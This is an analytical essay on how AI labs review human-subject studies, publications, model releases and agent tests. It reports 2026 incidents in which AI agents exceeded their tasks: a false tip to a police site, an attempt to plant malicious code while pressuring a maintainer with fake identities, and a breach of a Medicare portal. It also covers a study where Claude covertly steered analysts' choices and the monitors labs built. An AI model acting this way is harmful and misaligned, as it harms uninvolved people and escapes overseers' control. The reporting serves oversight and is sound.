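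Learning about a product early is most useful to a reviewer who is also free to object to it. Jake Metcalf, who studies technology ethics at the research institute Data & Society, wrote after Google closed its council that companies use "ethics" to mean two things. They are comfortable with the daily work of finding and reducing harms, but "terrified" of judging whether a harm is bad enough to cancel a product line. The edits to Google's papers are consistent with this. Axon's 2019 decision is a partial exception, because the company gave up a product that police might have wanted. But Smith had also cited the technology's limitations, so engineering reasons supported the ethical advice. They did not support the board's advice on the drone, which Axon overrode.

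Employees are in the weakest position because the managers whose projects they criticize, or those managers' superiors, can fire them. Outside members depend on the company only for access, so the nine who left Axon's board could resign in public with little to lose. Their resignations halted the drone project, which the board's vote had failed to stop. But members can resign only once, and the company chooses their replacements.

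Ryan Calo, the law professor who proposed consumer subject review boards in 2013, was one of the nine. A year after resigning, he still thought ethics was important, but he told The Markup that "law needs to be a backstop" because societies use law to decide what to forbid and what to require.

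## What do AI labs review today, and who decides?

The big AI labs send experiments on volunteers, analyses of customers' conversations, papers and new models to different reviewers, who ask different questions. Outsiders have the most say over experiments on volunteers. They have very little say over the rest, although new state laws are starting to give them a role in model releases.

### Studies with recruited participants

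Google DeepMind, Google's main AI lab, sends its experiments on people to a Human Behavioural Research Ethics Committee. The company runs the committee, but outside academics chair it and serve as its members. Google can't fire them, which was Rey Junco's test for Facebook's panel, but it can stop inviting them. The committee has an easier job than the council Google closed in 2019 because it judges particular studies, so a member who objects to a consent form can get it changed without having to influence the company's strategy.

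Microsoft Research has a federally registered board that reviews only academic work. Meta calls its committee an "IRB equivalent". That wording satisfies the NeurIPS checklist, but readers can't tell from it whether the committee would qualify as an IRB. A panel made up only of employees, like Facebook's in 2016, would not qualify.

OpenAI used an outside review board for a trial it ran with the MIT Media Lab. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the trial, which tested whether talking to ChatGPT every day affects loneliness and dependence. The researchers randomly assigned adults in the United States to nine groups, one for each combination of three chatbot versions and three kinds of conversation. One version used text, one had a neutral, professional voice, and one had a voice that OpenAI had instructed to be more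 emotionally engaging. Participants talked about whatever they liked, about set personal topics, or about set impersonal ones. They had to chat for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, and those who finished earned $100. Of the 2,539 people who enrolled, 981 finished.

OpenAI and MIT jointly obtained approval from WCG, a commercial board that reviews studies for a fee. Its review covered both the company's and the university's parts of the work, whereas Facebook's experiment had no outside review.

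The participants explicitly consented to the use of their conversations and survey answers. OpenAI removed personal information before passing the text and audio to MIT. The consent form and every survey listed sources of mental health support, and the researchers watched for extreme use but found none.

These precautions were reasonable, because nobody knew what a month of daily conversation would do. People who used the chatbot more were lonelier and more dependent on it by the end, and spent less time with other people. The differences were small. One standard deviation of extra daily use, roughly the gap between an average user and a fairly heavy one, was associated with 0.03 points more loneliness on a four-point scale and 0.10 points more dependence on a five-point scale. Participants also chose how long to talk, so the chatbot may not have caused these differences. The comparison between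 versions is more reliable because the researchers assigned versions at random. At average levels of use, people with either voice were slightly less lonely and less dependent than people with text, but the advantage faded among heavy users. Every group used a chatbot, so the trial cannot show whether using one makes people lonelier than not using one.

A board that charges a fee has a reason to keep its customers happy. OpenAI's managers couldn't fire the board's members, but they could take the next study to a different board. University boards have loyalties too, because they help protect their institution's grants and reputation. Counting the plans each board refused or changed would be a better way to compare them, but labs seldom publish such figures.

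### The coin-flip experiment

In October 2026 Anthropic published *Who's Aligned to Whom?* by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, which reports an experiment that withheld the most important fact about it from the participants. They were 50 analysts with experience in causal inference, the statistics of working out what caused what. Their task was to work with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to estimate how much an advisory program had helped the members of a fictional farming cooperative, and then to recommend expanding or ending the program.

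They faced four decisions about method, each with two defensible answers, such as whether to count every farm equally or give more weight to large ones. A coin flip determined which answer Claude would favor on each decision, and another determined which final recommendation it would favor. Hidden instructions told Claude to argue for its assigned side. According to Cornelißen (2026), in *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken*, the instructions also told it to stay honest, not to falsify data, and to change its mind if the data clearly pointed the other way.

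Across four decisions about method, the analysts chose Claude's side 86% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Analysts who had already taken a side switched 60% of the time when Claude disagreed. When they explained their choices afterwards, 77% repeated Claude's arguments, but only 15% mentioned Claude. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's.

The effect on the final recommendation is less certain. The coin flip for that decision moved it by 17 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. But in an exploratory analysis, the four earlier flips correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common answer.

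The situation was artificial, since Claude was told to take a side and the analysts knew statistics but not farming. But Claude isn't neutral without such instructions either. Cornelißen reports that it picked the same five options in 91% of test runs.

Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) tested the assumption that experts who hand work to an agent still make the decisions that matter. The researchers could hardly have tested it without hiding the coin flips, because an analyst who knew about them would have discounted Claude's advice. This kind of concealment is common in psychology, but it generally rules out the federal exemption for brief, harmless experiments, so a federally funded team would normally have needed review by an ethics board.

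A review board would probably have approved the experiment. The analysts knew they were in a study, the farms were fictional, and Claude made only honest arguments. The board's main condition would probably have been that the researchers explain the coin flips afterwards. This explanation matters more than usual because the study found that people mistook Claude's arguments for their own. An analyst who never learned about the coin flips might keep using a method that was chosen at random.

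Neither Cornelißen nor Wright (2026), in *Expert Judgement Can Be Easily Hacked by AI, Anthropic Study Finds*, mentions an ethics board or a debriefing. News reports often leave out these details, so this is only weak evidence that the study had neither. Wright reports that six participants guessed the study was about AI's influence on people and that none suspected a coin toss. That suggests the researchers asked participants about their suspicions, which is often how a debriefing starts.

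The researchers accepted one outside check. They registered their analysis plan with the Open Science Framework, a public archive. Registration stops researchers from changing their analysis to suit the results, but they registered the plan only after the first 17 participants, a third of the total, had started, which weakens the safeguard somewhat. Registration would not have protected the participants in any case, because nobody at the archive approves or refuses studies.

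### Users' conversations and product tests

The analysts at least knew somebody was studying them. People who use a chatbot at home generally don't know when a lab includes their conversations in a study, and the review those studies get is mostly about privacy.

Anthropic (2026) described this process in unusual detail because it opened the process to outsiders that spring. A language technology lab at Stanford, a psychology lab at Oxford, and METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, ran studies with Anthropic Insights, the tool Anthropic's staff use to study conversations with Claude. Each group wrote its own questions and analyzed roughly 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026.

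A researcher using the tool writes a question, such as what type of guidance a person is asking for. Claude answers it for every conversation, and the tool groups the answers into categories. The researcher sees only the categories and the percentage of conversations in each. Anthropic's legal and privacy reviewers check the results before releasing them, as they do for the company's own research. Imperial College London also audited the privacy protections.

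Under their contracts with Anthropic, the three groups could publish results that the company found inconvenient. Anthropic could review their work only to protect users' privacy and its own confidential information, to keep out anything that would help people break its usage rules, and to check accuracy. The accuracy check could be a loophole, because a company that dislikes a finding can usually find something to criticize in the method. Google also cited quality when it blocked the Stochastic Parrots paper. There is no sign that Anthropic used the clause this way, but it altered or removed some categories that described how users had got around its safeguards. These made up less than 5% of each study, and Anthropic told the researchers which ones it had changed and why.

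Under the Common Rule's definition, the users in these studies would generally not be human subjects, because the outside researchers never saw identifiable information about them. Anthropic's announcement mentions neither an ethics board nor any request for users' consent to the particular studies. A privacy reviewer asks whether anyone could recognize a user in the results, but some users might mind being studied even if no one could. The Oxford group studied how people feel while they talk to Claude, and found that users tended to be more positive when Claude was warmer. Facebook's emotional contagion study had a similar subject, although the Oxford group only observed past conversations.

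Anthropic's staff refine their questions over several weeks, but the outside groups couldn't, because a new privacy review for each revision would have made the studies impractical. They practiced instead on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations that leans toward casual and creative use. Some questions that worked well there produced misleading categories on real Claude conversations, and nobody could read those conversations to find the errors. Anthropic advised the groups on interpreting the results. Strict privacy protection made the studies safer for users but less reliable as science, and more review of this kind would involve some of the same tradeoff.

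Product tests get a different kind of check. Google's *Progress Report* (2026) describes expert risk reviews for the applications Google launches and extra protections for users under 18. People can choose whether to let the Gemini app use their other Google data, but agreeing to use that feature isn't consent to an experiment that compares two versions of it.

Participants in the MIT trial could refuse, had a list of places to get help, and had researchers watching for excessive use. A few hundred of them talked to a more emotionally engaging voice. A lab could give the same voice to a million customers as an A/B test, and no federal research rule would require any of those protections.

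### What staff may publish

DeepMind tightened its rules on publishing papers in early 2025. Seven current and former scientists told the Financial Times that the lab had introduced stricter vetting and more bureaucracy to protect its competitive edge, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). The Financial Times also reported a six-month embargo on some papers.

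An embargo does less harm to science than a refusal to publish, because the work still appears and other researchers can check it, though in such a fast-moving field they may no longer need it by then. Vetting is harder to assess because outsiders never hear about the papers that fail. Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, who runs the Norwegian AI startup Iris.ai, doubted that DeepMind would now release a project like AlphaFold, its system for predicting protein structures, as readily as it once did. Her company benefits when large labs give their research away, but many academic biologists would say the same.

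Google had brought lawyers and publicists into its 2020 review of "sensitive topics" to protect its reputation. The 2025 rules seem to have been mainly about competitors. In both cases the company decided, and an author who disagreed had no outside body to appeal to.

The best-known dispute at OpenAI concerned its economic research. Wired reported in December 2025 that the economist Tom Cunningham had left after complaining to colleagues that the economic research team was under pressure to advocate for the company. OpenAI defended the team's work as rigorous. Outsiders can't settle the dispute without seeing the results that supposedly went unpublished.

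Labs do publish some findings that reflect badly on their products. OpenAI staff co-authored a paper linking heavy use of ChatGPT to loneliness, and Anthropic reported that experts follow Claude's advice without noticing. These cases don't show how much other bad news the companies have withheld. Outside partners probably make findings harder to withhold. If OpenAI had tried to drop the ChatGPT study, its co-authors at MIT would likely have objected.

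Labs sometimes have better reasons to withhold research than protecting their reputation. On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), they wrote that the discoveries came from testing unreleased models and that they had told the US government first. They named no algorithms and are keeping their methods secret. Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026).

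Secrecy seems right here, at least for now. Organizations need years to replace their cryptography, but an attacker could start using a published method at once. Secrecy also means that independent cryptographers can't look for mistakes or work on repairs, and operators don't know which of their systems to fix first. The companies reduced that problem by stating that the weaknesses do not affect the newer American standards, designed to resist quantum computers. Operators can switch to those without knowing what is wrong with the old ones.

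Two companies nevertheless made a decision that affects nearly everyone who uses the internet, and no standing body exists to tell them when to publish. Security researchers have long kept flaws secret until a fix is ready, but in those cases it is usually clear who has to write the fix and when it is done. Here the companies decide when to end the secrecy, perhaps with advice from governments.

### Who can stop a release

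Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum approves the release of its models. Google describes what the forum does but doesn't name its members. Google also has an AGI Futures Council of its senior managers and board members of its parent company, Alphabet. The council advises on the long-term opportunities and risks of AI that can match people at most tasks. Like the 2019 council, it can only make recommendations, but its members come from the company's own leadership.

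The forum works under a safety framework that sets thresholds Google calls "Critical Capability Levels". A model crosses one when it could do severe harm without extra safeguards, for example by helping with cyberattacks or manipulating people on a large scale. Before releasing Gemini 3 in late 2025, Google tested the model against these thresholds, and it published a report on why it judged the model safe. It gave early access to the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and obtained assessments from Apollo Research and other independent testers.

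Those outsiders supplied evidence, but Google made the decision. Outside academics therefore look after the interests of volunteers in DeepMind experiments, but as far as Google has disclosed, only its own staff do this for the far larger number of people who will use a new Gemini model.

OpenAI has given people who are not its employees more formal power. In September 2024 it announced that a committee of its board, chaired by Carnegie Mellon professor Zico Kolter, could delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. This is closer to an IRB's power than anything at the other labs. But unlike an IRB's outside member, the committee's members are directors with a duty to look after the company's interests. Meta's and Microsoft's frameworks, both from 2025, leave the decision to company executives.

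From 2023, Anthropic's framework committed the company to pause if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle, a promise that no committee could easily waive. The company dropped its unilateral commitments to pause in February 2026. In November the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, organized a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company", and the organizers cited the February decision, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026).

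There is a serious argument for what Anthropic did. If one lab stops and its competitors carry on, the most dangerous models will still be built, possibly by a less careful company. A lab's promise to pause even if others don't could then make the world slightly worse. But every lab can always make this argument, and if they all accept it, no framework will ever stop anything. Outsiders also have little reason to rely on a lab's next promise if it drops the last one when it becomes too hard to keep. The argument would support a pause that took effect once other labs agreed to the same terms.

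The coin-flip study raises another doubt about release decisions, whoever makes them. Wright points out that safety researchers already rely heavily on AI agents to examine the recorded reasoning of other models. If an agent prepares the analysis, the people who sign it may be approving choices the agent made for them. According to Cornelißen, the researchers concluded similarly that a signature on a recommendation is becoming weaker proof of independent judgment. They tested one task with one agent, so it is unclear whether experienced safety reviewers would defer as much. A lab could find out by repeating the experiment with its own reviewers.

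A release review also can't help if something goes wrong while the lab is still testing the model, as happened several times in 2026.

### What three states require

California, New York and Illinois have started to regulate how AI labs review releases. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of advanced models to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents within 15 days. It also protects employees who report dangers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must also publish a framework, and must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

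Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, beginning in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). These audits are closer to outside review than anything in the other two laws. But an annual audit is a poor fit for labs that release several models a year, and a company can launch a model without waiting for the auditor.

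None of these duties requires a company to get permission for a release. The laws work mainly by making companies' promises public, so that journalists, employees and state officials can compare what a company does with what it wrote. This does little if the promises are weak, and a company still sets its own thresholds and can publish a weaker framework than last year's. The penalties are also modest. New York's fine for a first violation is up to $1 million, which is at most 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company the law covers.

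The three laws also barely affect the other kinds of review. They deal with dangerous models, so a lab would not normally break them by hiding something from its volunteers or blocking an embarrassing paper.

| What the lab reviews | Question asked | Who decides | Outside member? | Power to refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Studies with recruited participants | Are the risks to participants acceptable, and have they properly agreed? | An ethics board: DeepMind's own committee, WCG for the OpenAI and MIT trial, Microsoft's registered board, Meta's "IRB equivalent" | Yes at DeepMind, WCG and Microsoft; unclear at Meta | Yes for WCG and Microsoft's board, but the law seldom makes a lab ask; unclear at DeepMind and Meta |
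| Users' data and product tests | Does the work protect privacy, and is the product safe enough? | Legal, privacy and risk staff | No, though Imperial College London audited Anthropic's pilot | Yes, but the reviewers work for the company |
| Publication | Would the paper help competitors or attackers, or embarrass the company? | Managers | No | Yes |
| Release | Do the safeguards reduce the danger enough? | DeepMind's launch forum; executives at most other labs | Outside testers give evidence; OpenAI's board committee has a professor as chair | Yes, though the company can rewrite its own framework |

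## Who reviews tests in which AI agents reach people outside the lab?

In the summer of 2026, AI agents that were supposed to be doing tasks for their testers broke into outside computer systems, sent false information to a police website and tried to deceive a programmer. An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser. Nobody had asked the people affected for consent, and some organizations learned what had happened only months later. Unlike the researchers behind the Linux and Reddit experiments, the testers did not intend to involve strangers, so nobody wrote a study plan that mentioned them.

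### Three incidents

In July, Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and then perform them, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). One page belonged to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, and Claude submitted a form there saying it might have information about a case. The site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to the police. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes other cases, some on sites run by federal, state and local agencies, in which Claude submitted a form it should not have or got around a restriction on data. Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal real-world impact.

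The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had a more serious incident the same month. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI ran a cybersecurity exercise 122 times with seven models, and in 10 of the runs an agent went beyond the exercise and acted against real people or organizations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by an OpenAI model. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and used fake identities to pressure the maintainer, who refused to accept it. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that the model also mistook two uninvolved software developers for legitimate targets. AISI found no resulting harm, but wrote that in several cases "the margin between failure and success was narrow".

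In the third incident, OpenAI asked an internal agent without the usual safeguards to research medical spending. The agent broke into a web portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance, and retrieved non-public data, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records.

| Incident | Agent acted | Tester knew | Affected organization told | Longest possible delay |
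|---|---|---|---|---|
| False tip to Philadelphia police | 18 July | Not stated | 7 October | 81 days |
| AISI's cybersecurity exercise | 25–28 July | 28 July | By 4 August (GitHub, which hosts the project) | 10 days |
| Medicare statistics portal | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September | 83 days |

AISI responded much faster than OpenAI because its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system, and staff stopped every run within an hour. OpenAI found the Medicare breach in a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", then took about four weeks to email the Australian agency responsible. The email went to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, where staff first saw it the next day. The Australian prime minister said OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*). But the government caused some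 of the delay, since the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office from that inbox.

Anthropic briefed the White House and notified each agency involved in its cases. It did not name the organizations, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Those are good reasons, but outsiders can't check whether the individuals affected were ever told. In ordinary research that uses deception, an ethics board would normally decide before the study who will be told afterwards and when.

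### What approval the tests had

AISI deliberately gave the agents access to the open internet and switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks, to find out the most the models could do. It had considered the risk and judged it acceptable for earlier models, but "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough" as they improved. AISI describes no ethics review of the exercise. Neither Fortune nor Information Age mentions outside approval for the Anthropic and OpenAI tasks, though news reports could easily have left it out.

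A reviewer would probably have made a difference to the Philadelphia test. Anyone who read a plan to let an agent perform tasks on randomly chosen web pages would have asked what happens when a page contains a form that goes to a real person. Anthropic could have stopped the agent before it submitted anything. According to a summary on a Korean programmers' forum, *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), Anthropic thinks it might have avoided some failures if its instructions had clearly stated the targets, the permitted actions and the limits of the network. Review boards expect to find such details in a protocol.

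The AISI exercise is harder to judge. AISI wrote that it had not anticipated that agents would use the internet against real people, and a committee might not have anticipated it either. But by 23 July, two days before the agents' first such action, scientists were commenting publicly in Scimex's *Expert Reaction* (2026) on an OpenAI test in which models had attacked an outside organization without being told to. AISI gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools, but it already used finer network controls in all its other evaluations. A reviewer could have asked whether this exercise could use them too.

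### Were any of these people human subjects?

The Common Rule almost certainly did not apply to any of the three incidents, because two of the testers were private companies and the third was part of the British government. An American university running the same tests on a federal grant would have needed a board's approval only if the tests involved human subjects, meaning people about whom the researchers obtain information.

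The software maintainer has the best claim to being a human subject. An agent that AISI was running communicated with the maintainer, and AISI's records include what happened. Contact through software still counts as interaction, just as a researcher who sends a survey by automated email interacts with the people who answer it. The better argument against the claim rests on the word "about" in the definition. AISI wanted information about the models, and the maintainer's refusal mattered to it mainly as evidence of what Mythos 5 had tried to do. On the reading that Kaushik and colleagues proposed for crowdworkers, the maintainer therefore falls outside the definition.

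Garfinkel's test is whether a study would still be useful without real people. It leads to the same answer, because AISI's exercise would have worked better if everyone the agents met had been simulated. The Minnesota study of Linux depended on deceiving real maintainers, yet the university's board decided that it was not research on people. A similar board seems very unlikely to reach the opposite conclusion about a deception that nobody planned.

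The Philadelphia police have a weaker claim to being research subjects. No officer saw the tip before Anthropic got in touch, and Anthropic learned nothing about the staff who run the site. Relatives of murder victims had the most at stake, but they would be even further from meeting the definition. If an investigator had followed up the tip, an experiment on web browsing might have given a family false hope, and the family still would not have counted as its subjects.

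Under the definition, whether a test involves human subjects could also depend on what an agent happens to find, which a board can't know when it decides whether to review the test. In the Medicare case, Australia's prime minister said that no personal information was believed to have been accessed, according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026). If the agent had retrieved named patients' records and OpenAI's staff had analyzed them, those patients might have counted as human subjects under the part of the definition that covers identifiable private information. The Menlo Report's idea of "human-harming research" avoids this problem because it depends on whom a study might hurt.

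### An agent that did have ethics approval

AI agents can run studies with people under ordinary ethics review. *Closing the empirical loop* (Wehr, Rideaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built by the Brisbane company Explore Science that proposes hypotheses, designs psychology experiments, analyzes the data and writes the papers. It ran an online study of visual memory and mental rotation with 288 participants, then used the same data for two more studies. Computing cost about $114 per study, and participant payments cost about $4,500.

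The Bellberry Human Research Ethics Committee approved the work and limited the agents to particular tasks and tools that psychologists had already validated. Participants saw an information page and gave consent before they started. The system could have launched the study with a single command, but the researchers had it prepare a draft, then checked the settings and launched the study by hand. Two experimenters monitored messages from participants throughout, and the system never had access to identifying information.

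The committee approved a set of boundaries, and people controlled the step at which the study reached the public, so the committee did not have to predict everything the agents might propose. This was an easy case, since everyone the system dealt with had signed up for a study and the tasks were harmless. Still, the same arrangement would have suited Anthropic's web test, where a person could have checked each form before Claude sent it.

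Peer reviewers can also become part of an AI experiment. Wehr and colleagues mention an earlier system that produced machine learning papers from start to finish, one of which passed peer review for a scientific workshop. If experimenters use the reviews to judge such a paper, the reviewers are in much the same position as crowdworkers who label text. But if the experiment tests whether reviewers can recognize a machine's work, they are probably human subjects, because the reviews are then information about them.

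Either way, the experimenters know in advance whose time they will use. They can ask the organizers for permission, withdraw the paper afterwards and tell the reviewers what it was. NeurIPS already gets an IRB's approval for randomized experiments on its reviewing process, and outsiders who want to experiment on reviewers could reasonably be expected to get it too. But when an agent may decide halfway through a test to contact a maintainer, the experimenters can't ask that person's permission beforehand, because they don't know who it will be.

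### What the testers changed

The testers responded mainly by adding technical controls. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. According to the Korean summary, the ban lasts until the company has confirmed its security and monitoring measures. Anthropic had already built a monitor that blocks an agent's attempt to escape a test environment, ends the task and alerts a person, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. That monitor would probably not have stopped a false police tip, because Claude was using a website it had been given access to. OpenAI introduced alerts that reach its safety staff within 30 minutes and pause the model automatically if nobody resolves them in that time, Fortune (2026) reported.

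AISI's change is the closest to prior review. Its staff must now justify giving an agent internet access, which used to be the default for its cybersecurity exercises, but AISI itself will judge those justifications. It is also adding checks that each task can be solved in the intended way, because some agents had wrongly concluded that they could succeed only by going beyond the exercise.

So far, outsiders have been brought in after the tests have run. AISI said in August that it intended to have the nonprofit METR review its incident. After separate cybersecurity incidents involving Claude models, Anthropic published a transcript so that others could build on its analysis. Outside reviewers can examine an incident in far more detail than an ethics board could examine a plan, but they can't protect anyone from a test that has already run.

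### The case for prior review, and the cost

Public proposals are still vague. In a statement quoted in Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), Anthropic called for "a broader conversation" about how to evaluate agents safely. An expert quoted by Scimex wanted common standards for the organizations that design, test and operate such systems, so that they could not shift responsibility by claiming that "The AI went rogue". Neither proposed an ethics board. The European Union's AI Act provides a more definite model, a 30-day approval process for real-world tests, but most general-purpose agents fall outside it.

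The main objection to prior review is that it would slow safety testing. AISI tests models for dangers before their public release, so a month's wait could mean that a model goes on sale before anyone has examined it. Reviewers might also insist on restrictions that make a model look safer than it is. Real attackers have internet access, so a test without it may miss what they could do. A committee also couldn't review billions of runs one at a time.

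The last difficulty is the easiest to solve, because a reviewer could approve a type of test instead of each run. The approval would cover the test's network access, monitoring and plan for notifying outsiders. Most tests need no contact with the outside world and could skip review. Approval would have to lapse whenever a tester moved to a substantially more capable model, since AISI's mistake was to rely on a judgment about older models. An IRB's yearly check would be too slow to catch such changes.

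Losing realism is a more serious drawback, and simulations only partly avoid it. For *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the exercise in simulation, with no outsiders at risk, to find out why the model had behaved as it did. The model frequently concluded, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to take bad behavior seriously even when a model thinks it is in a simulation. If they are right, testers can learn a good deal without exposing strangers to the agent. Their findings also count against any test plan that relies on the model to recognize real people and leave them alone.

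Review limited to formal tests would still miss cases that arise during routine work. Anthropic's October report covers both evaluations and the company's own everyday use of Claude, and a false message does a stranger the same harm in either setting. Companies could also avoid review by describing a test as ordinary use, much as they can describe an experiment on customers as product development. A rule based on what an agent can do to outsiders would be harder to avoid than one based on whether its operator is doing research.

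## Does review before publication change what researchers do?

Anthropic's test began as a plan, so a reviewer could have asked beforehand what the agent would do with a web form. Most ethics reviewers in computing see a paper only after the researchers have collected their data and run their experiments. The best evidence on whether objections still matter at that stage comes from papers that a conference flagged and rejected, and that later appeared elsewhere.

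The easiest way for authors to respond to an objection is to change the wording, for instance by adding a paragraph on possible misuse. They can also change their procedures by asking people for consent, removing names from a dataset or restricting who may download a model. Changing their methods may mean collecting new data or repeating much of the work. They can also drop the project, or never start it because they expect objections. Hecht hoped that impact statements would affect people's decisions in this way, but published papers don't show which projects were never started.

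### Flagged papers that came back

Nishi and colleagues studied ICLR because it publishes all its submissions, including the rejected ones. They collected 47,893 submissions from 2021 to 2026 and 185,194 reviews, and found that reviewers had flagged 2,498 papers for ethics review. Of these, 1,857 were rejected or withdrawn. The team then searched a catalog of scholarly work for later versions, using titles, surnames and distinctive terms from the abstracts. They checked 601 likely matches by hand and kept 446.

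For each pair, they found the ethical concern in the original review and compared the parts of the two versions that it affected:

| What changed after the flag | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing relevant | 217 | 49% |
| Mainly the wording | 153 | 34% |
| Procedures and methods | 57 | 13% |
| Mainly procedures | 14 | 3% |
| Mainly methods | 5 | 1% |

Authors returned 370 papers, or 83%, with the relevant research unchanged. For the other 76, they took steps such as adding safety evaluations, obtaining consent or IRB review, removing identifying details, or changing how they released their data.

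Nishi and colleagues also read the full review histories of 25 papers. Authors often answered the ethical criticism at length while reviewers could still raise their scores, and some made concessions that were missing from the next version. This is a reason to doubt that NeurIPS authors kept the promises they made to ethics reviewers in 2021, most of which the conference never checked.

In most of the 25 cases, only one reviewer out of three to five had raised the concern, and the rest discussed technical problems. At least once, the reviewer who raised the ethical concern gave the paper a higher score than the others. An author in that position would reasonably conclude that ethics was not why the paper was rejected.

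Only three of the 25 authors the team invited gave an interview. One described peer review as existing "mostly to filter out papers". Another had rewritten the introduction and abstract, left the methods and results almost unchanged, and compared review to a coin flip. The third accepted several concerns as fair but thought the central one was about presentation. That author's team cut the disputed material, rewrote the introduction for computer scientists, and recruited 5,000 participants for another round of annotation, so its changes went beyond presentation. Three volunteers are too few to show what most authors think, but their accounts are consistent with the counts. They treated reviewers as editors who decide what appears in print, and saw the choice of what to research as their own.

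### How much weight the 17% can bear

The study has no comparison group. Some of the 76 would have added a safety evaluation anyway, because technical reviewers wanted more experiments or because the project had moved on. A fair test would apply the same coding to rejected papers that nobody had flagged and count how many also added consent procedures or safety evaluations. If 10% did, flags would account for much less than 17%.

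Mistaken flags have the opposite effect, making review look less effective. A reviewer ticked a box to flag each of the 2,498 papers, and reviewers often tick it wrongly, as the NeurIPS chairs found when they read the unexplained flags from 2022. An author who gets a baseless flag should change nothing, but in this study that counts as a failure of review. In six of the 25 cases that Nishi and colleagues read closely, the authors had apparently been following the relevant practice all along. If, for illustration, half of the 446 flags were mistaken and none of the 76 changes came from those, the rate of change among justified flags would be 76 out of 223, or 34%.

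The larger uncertainty is about the papers that never turned up. The team traced 24% of the 1,857, which leaves 1,411 unaccounted for. Treat each resubmission as one paper, and count all 76 changes as effects of the flag:

- If none of the untraced authors changed anything, the share who changed their research is 76 / 1,857, or 4%.
- If every one of them dropped the project because of the flag, it is (76 + 1,411) / 1,857, or 80%.

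Neither extreme is believable, and the upper one is much less likely than the lower. Rejected papers usually have technical faults too, so an abandoned project is weak evidence that an ethics flag caused its authors to drop it. The search will also have missed some papers whose authors changed the title and scope. Of the 2,498 flags, 1,100 (44%) come from the 2026 conference, so many of those authors had only months to publish again.

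The 17% is not a reliable estimate for the middle either. The traced papers exclude any that researchers abandoned because they took an objection seriously, and Nishi and colleagues acknowledge that they may have underestimated the effect for this reason. They also left out the 641 flagged papers that were neither rejected by ICLR nor withdrawn. A conference has the most power over papers like these because it can require changes before publishing them, as NeurIPS did with eight papers in 2021.

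The study does support the narrower finding that authors who resubmit a flagged paper after a rejection usually leave the research unchanged. This is what we would expect if authors know that the next reviewers may miss the problem. At NeurIPS in 2021, when one committee flagged a paper, a second committee raised the same flag only about one time in seven. But the finding is poor evidence about what happens when an ethics reviewer examines a paper and the conference insists on a change, because many of the resubmitted papers may never have reached an ethics reviewer.

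Changing a paper's wording can still be useful. If a paper reports that its system fails for some group of people, a hospital may decide not to buy the system. But if reviewers objected that people in a dataset never agreed to be included, adding a paragraph doesn't help those people.

### Review before the money arrives

Stanford University tried asking much earlier, before AI projects get their grants. Bernstein, Levi and colleagues (2021) describe the university's review panel, known as the ESR, in *Ethics and Society Review of Artificial Intelligence Research*. Most AI research at Stanford goes ahead without IRB review, so they looked for another point at which the university has leverage over researchers, and chose funding. The panel began work in 2020 with the grant competitions of the university's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI). Researchers could not receive the money until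 they had completed the review process.

Applicants send a short statement with the proposal. In the first part they describe the risks to society, to groups within it and to the rest of the world. In the second they set out principles for reducing those risks and explain which design decisions follow from them. Bernstein and colleagues added the second part because early applicants had named a risk and then argued it was unlikely.

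The institute judges scientific merit as usual and sends the ESR panel the proposals it wants to fund. At least two professors read each proposal, one from the project's broad field and one with a different perspective. They score their concern from 1 to 5 and write comments, but applicants see only the comments. The panel meets to discuss the worrying proposals and asks some teams to respond, sometimes more than once. It then sends a recommendation to the institute, which makes the final decision. The ESR has less power than an IRB, whose refusal is binding, but it covers the wider consequences that an IRB must leave out.

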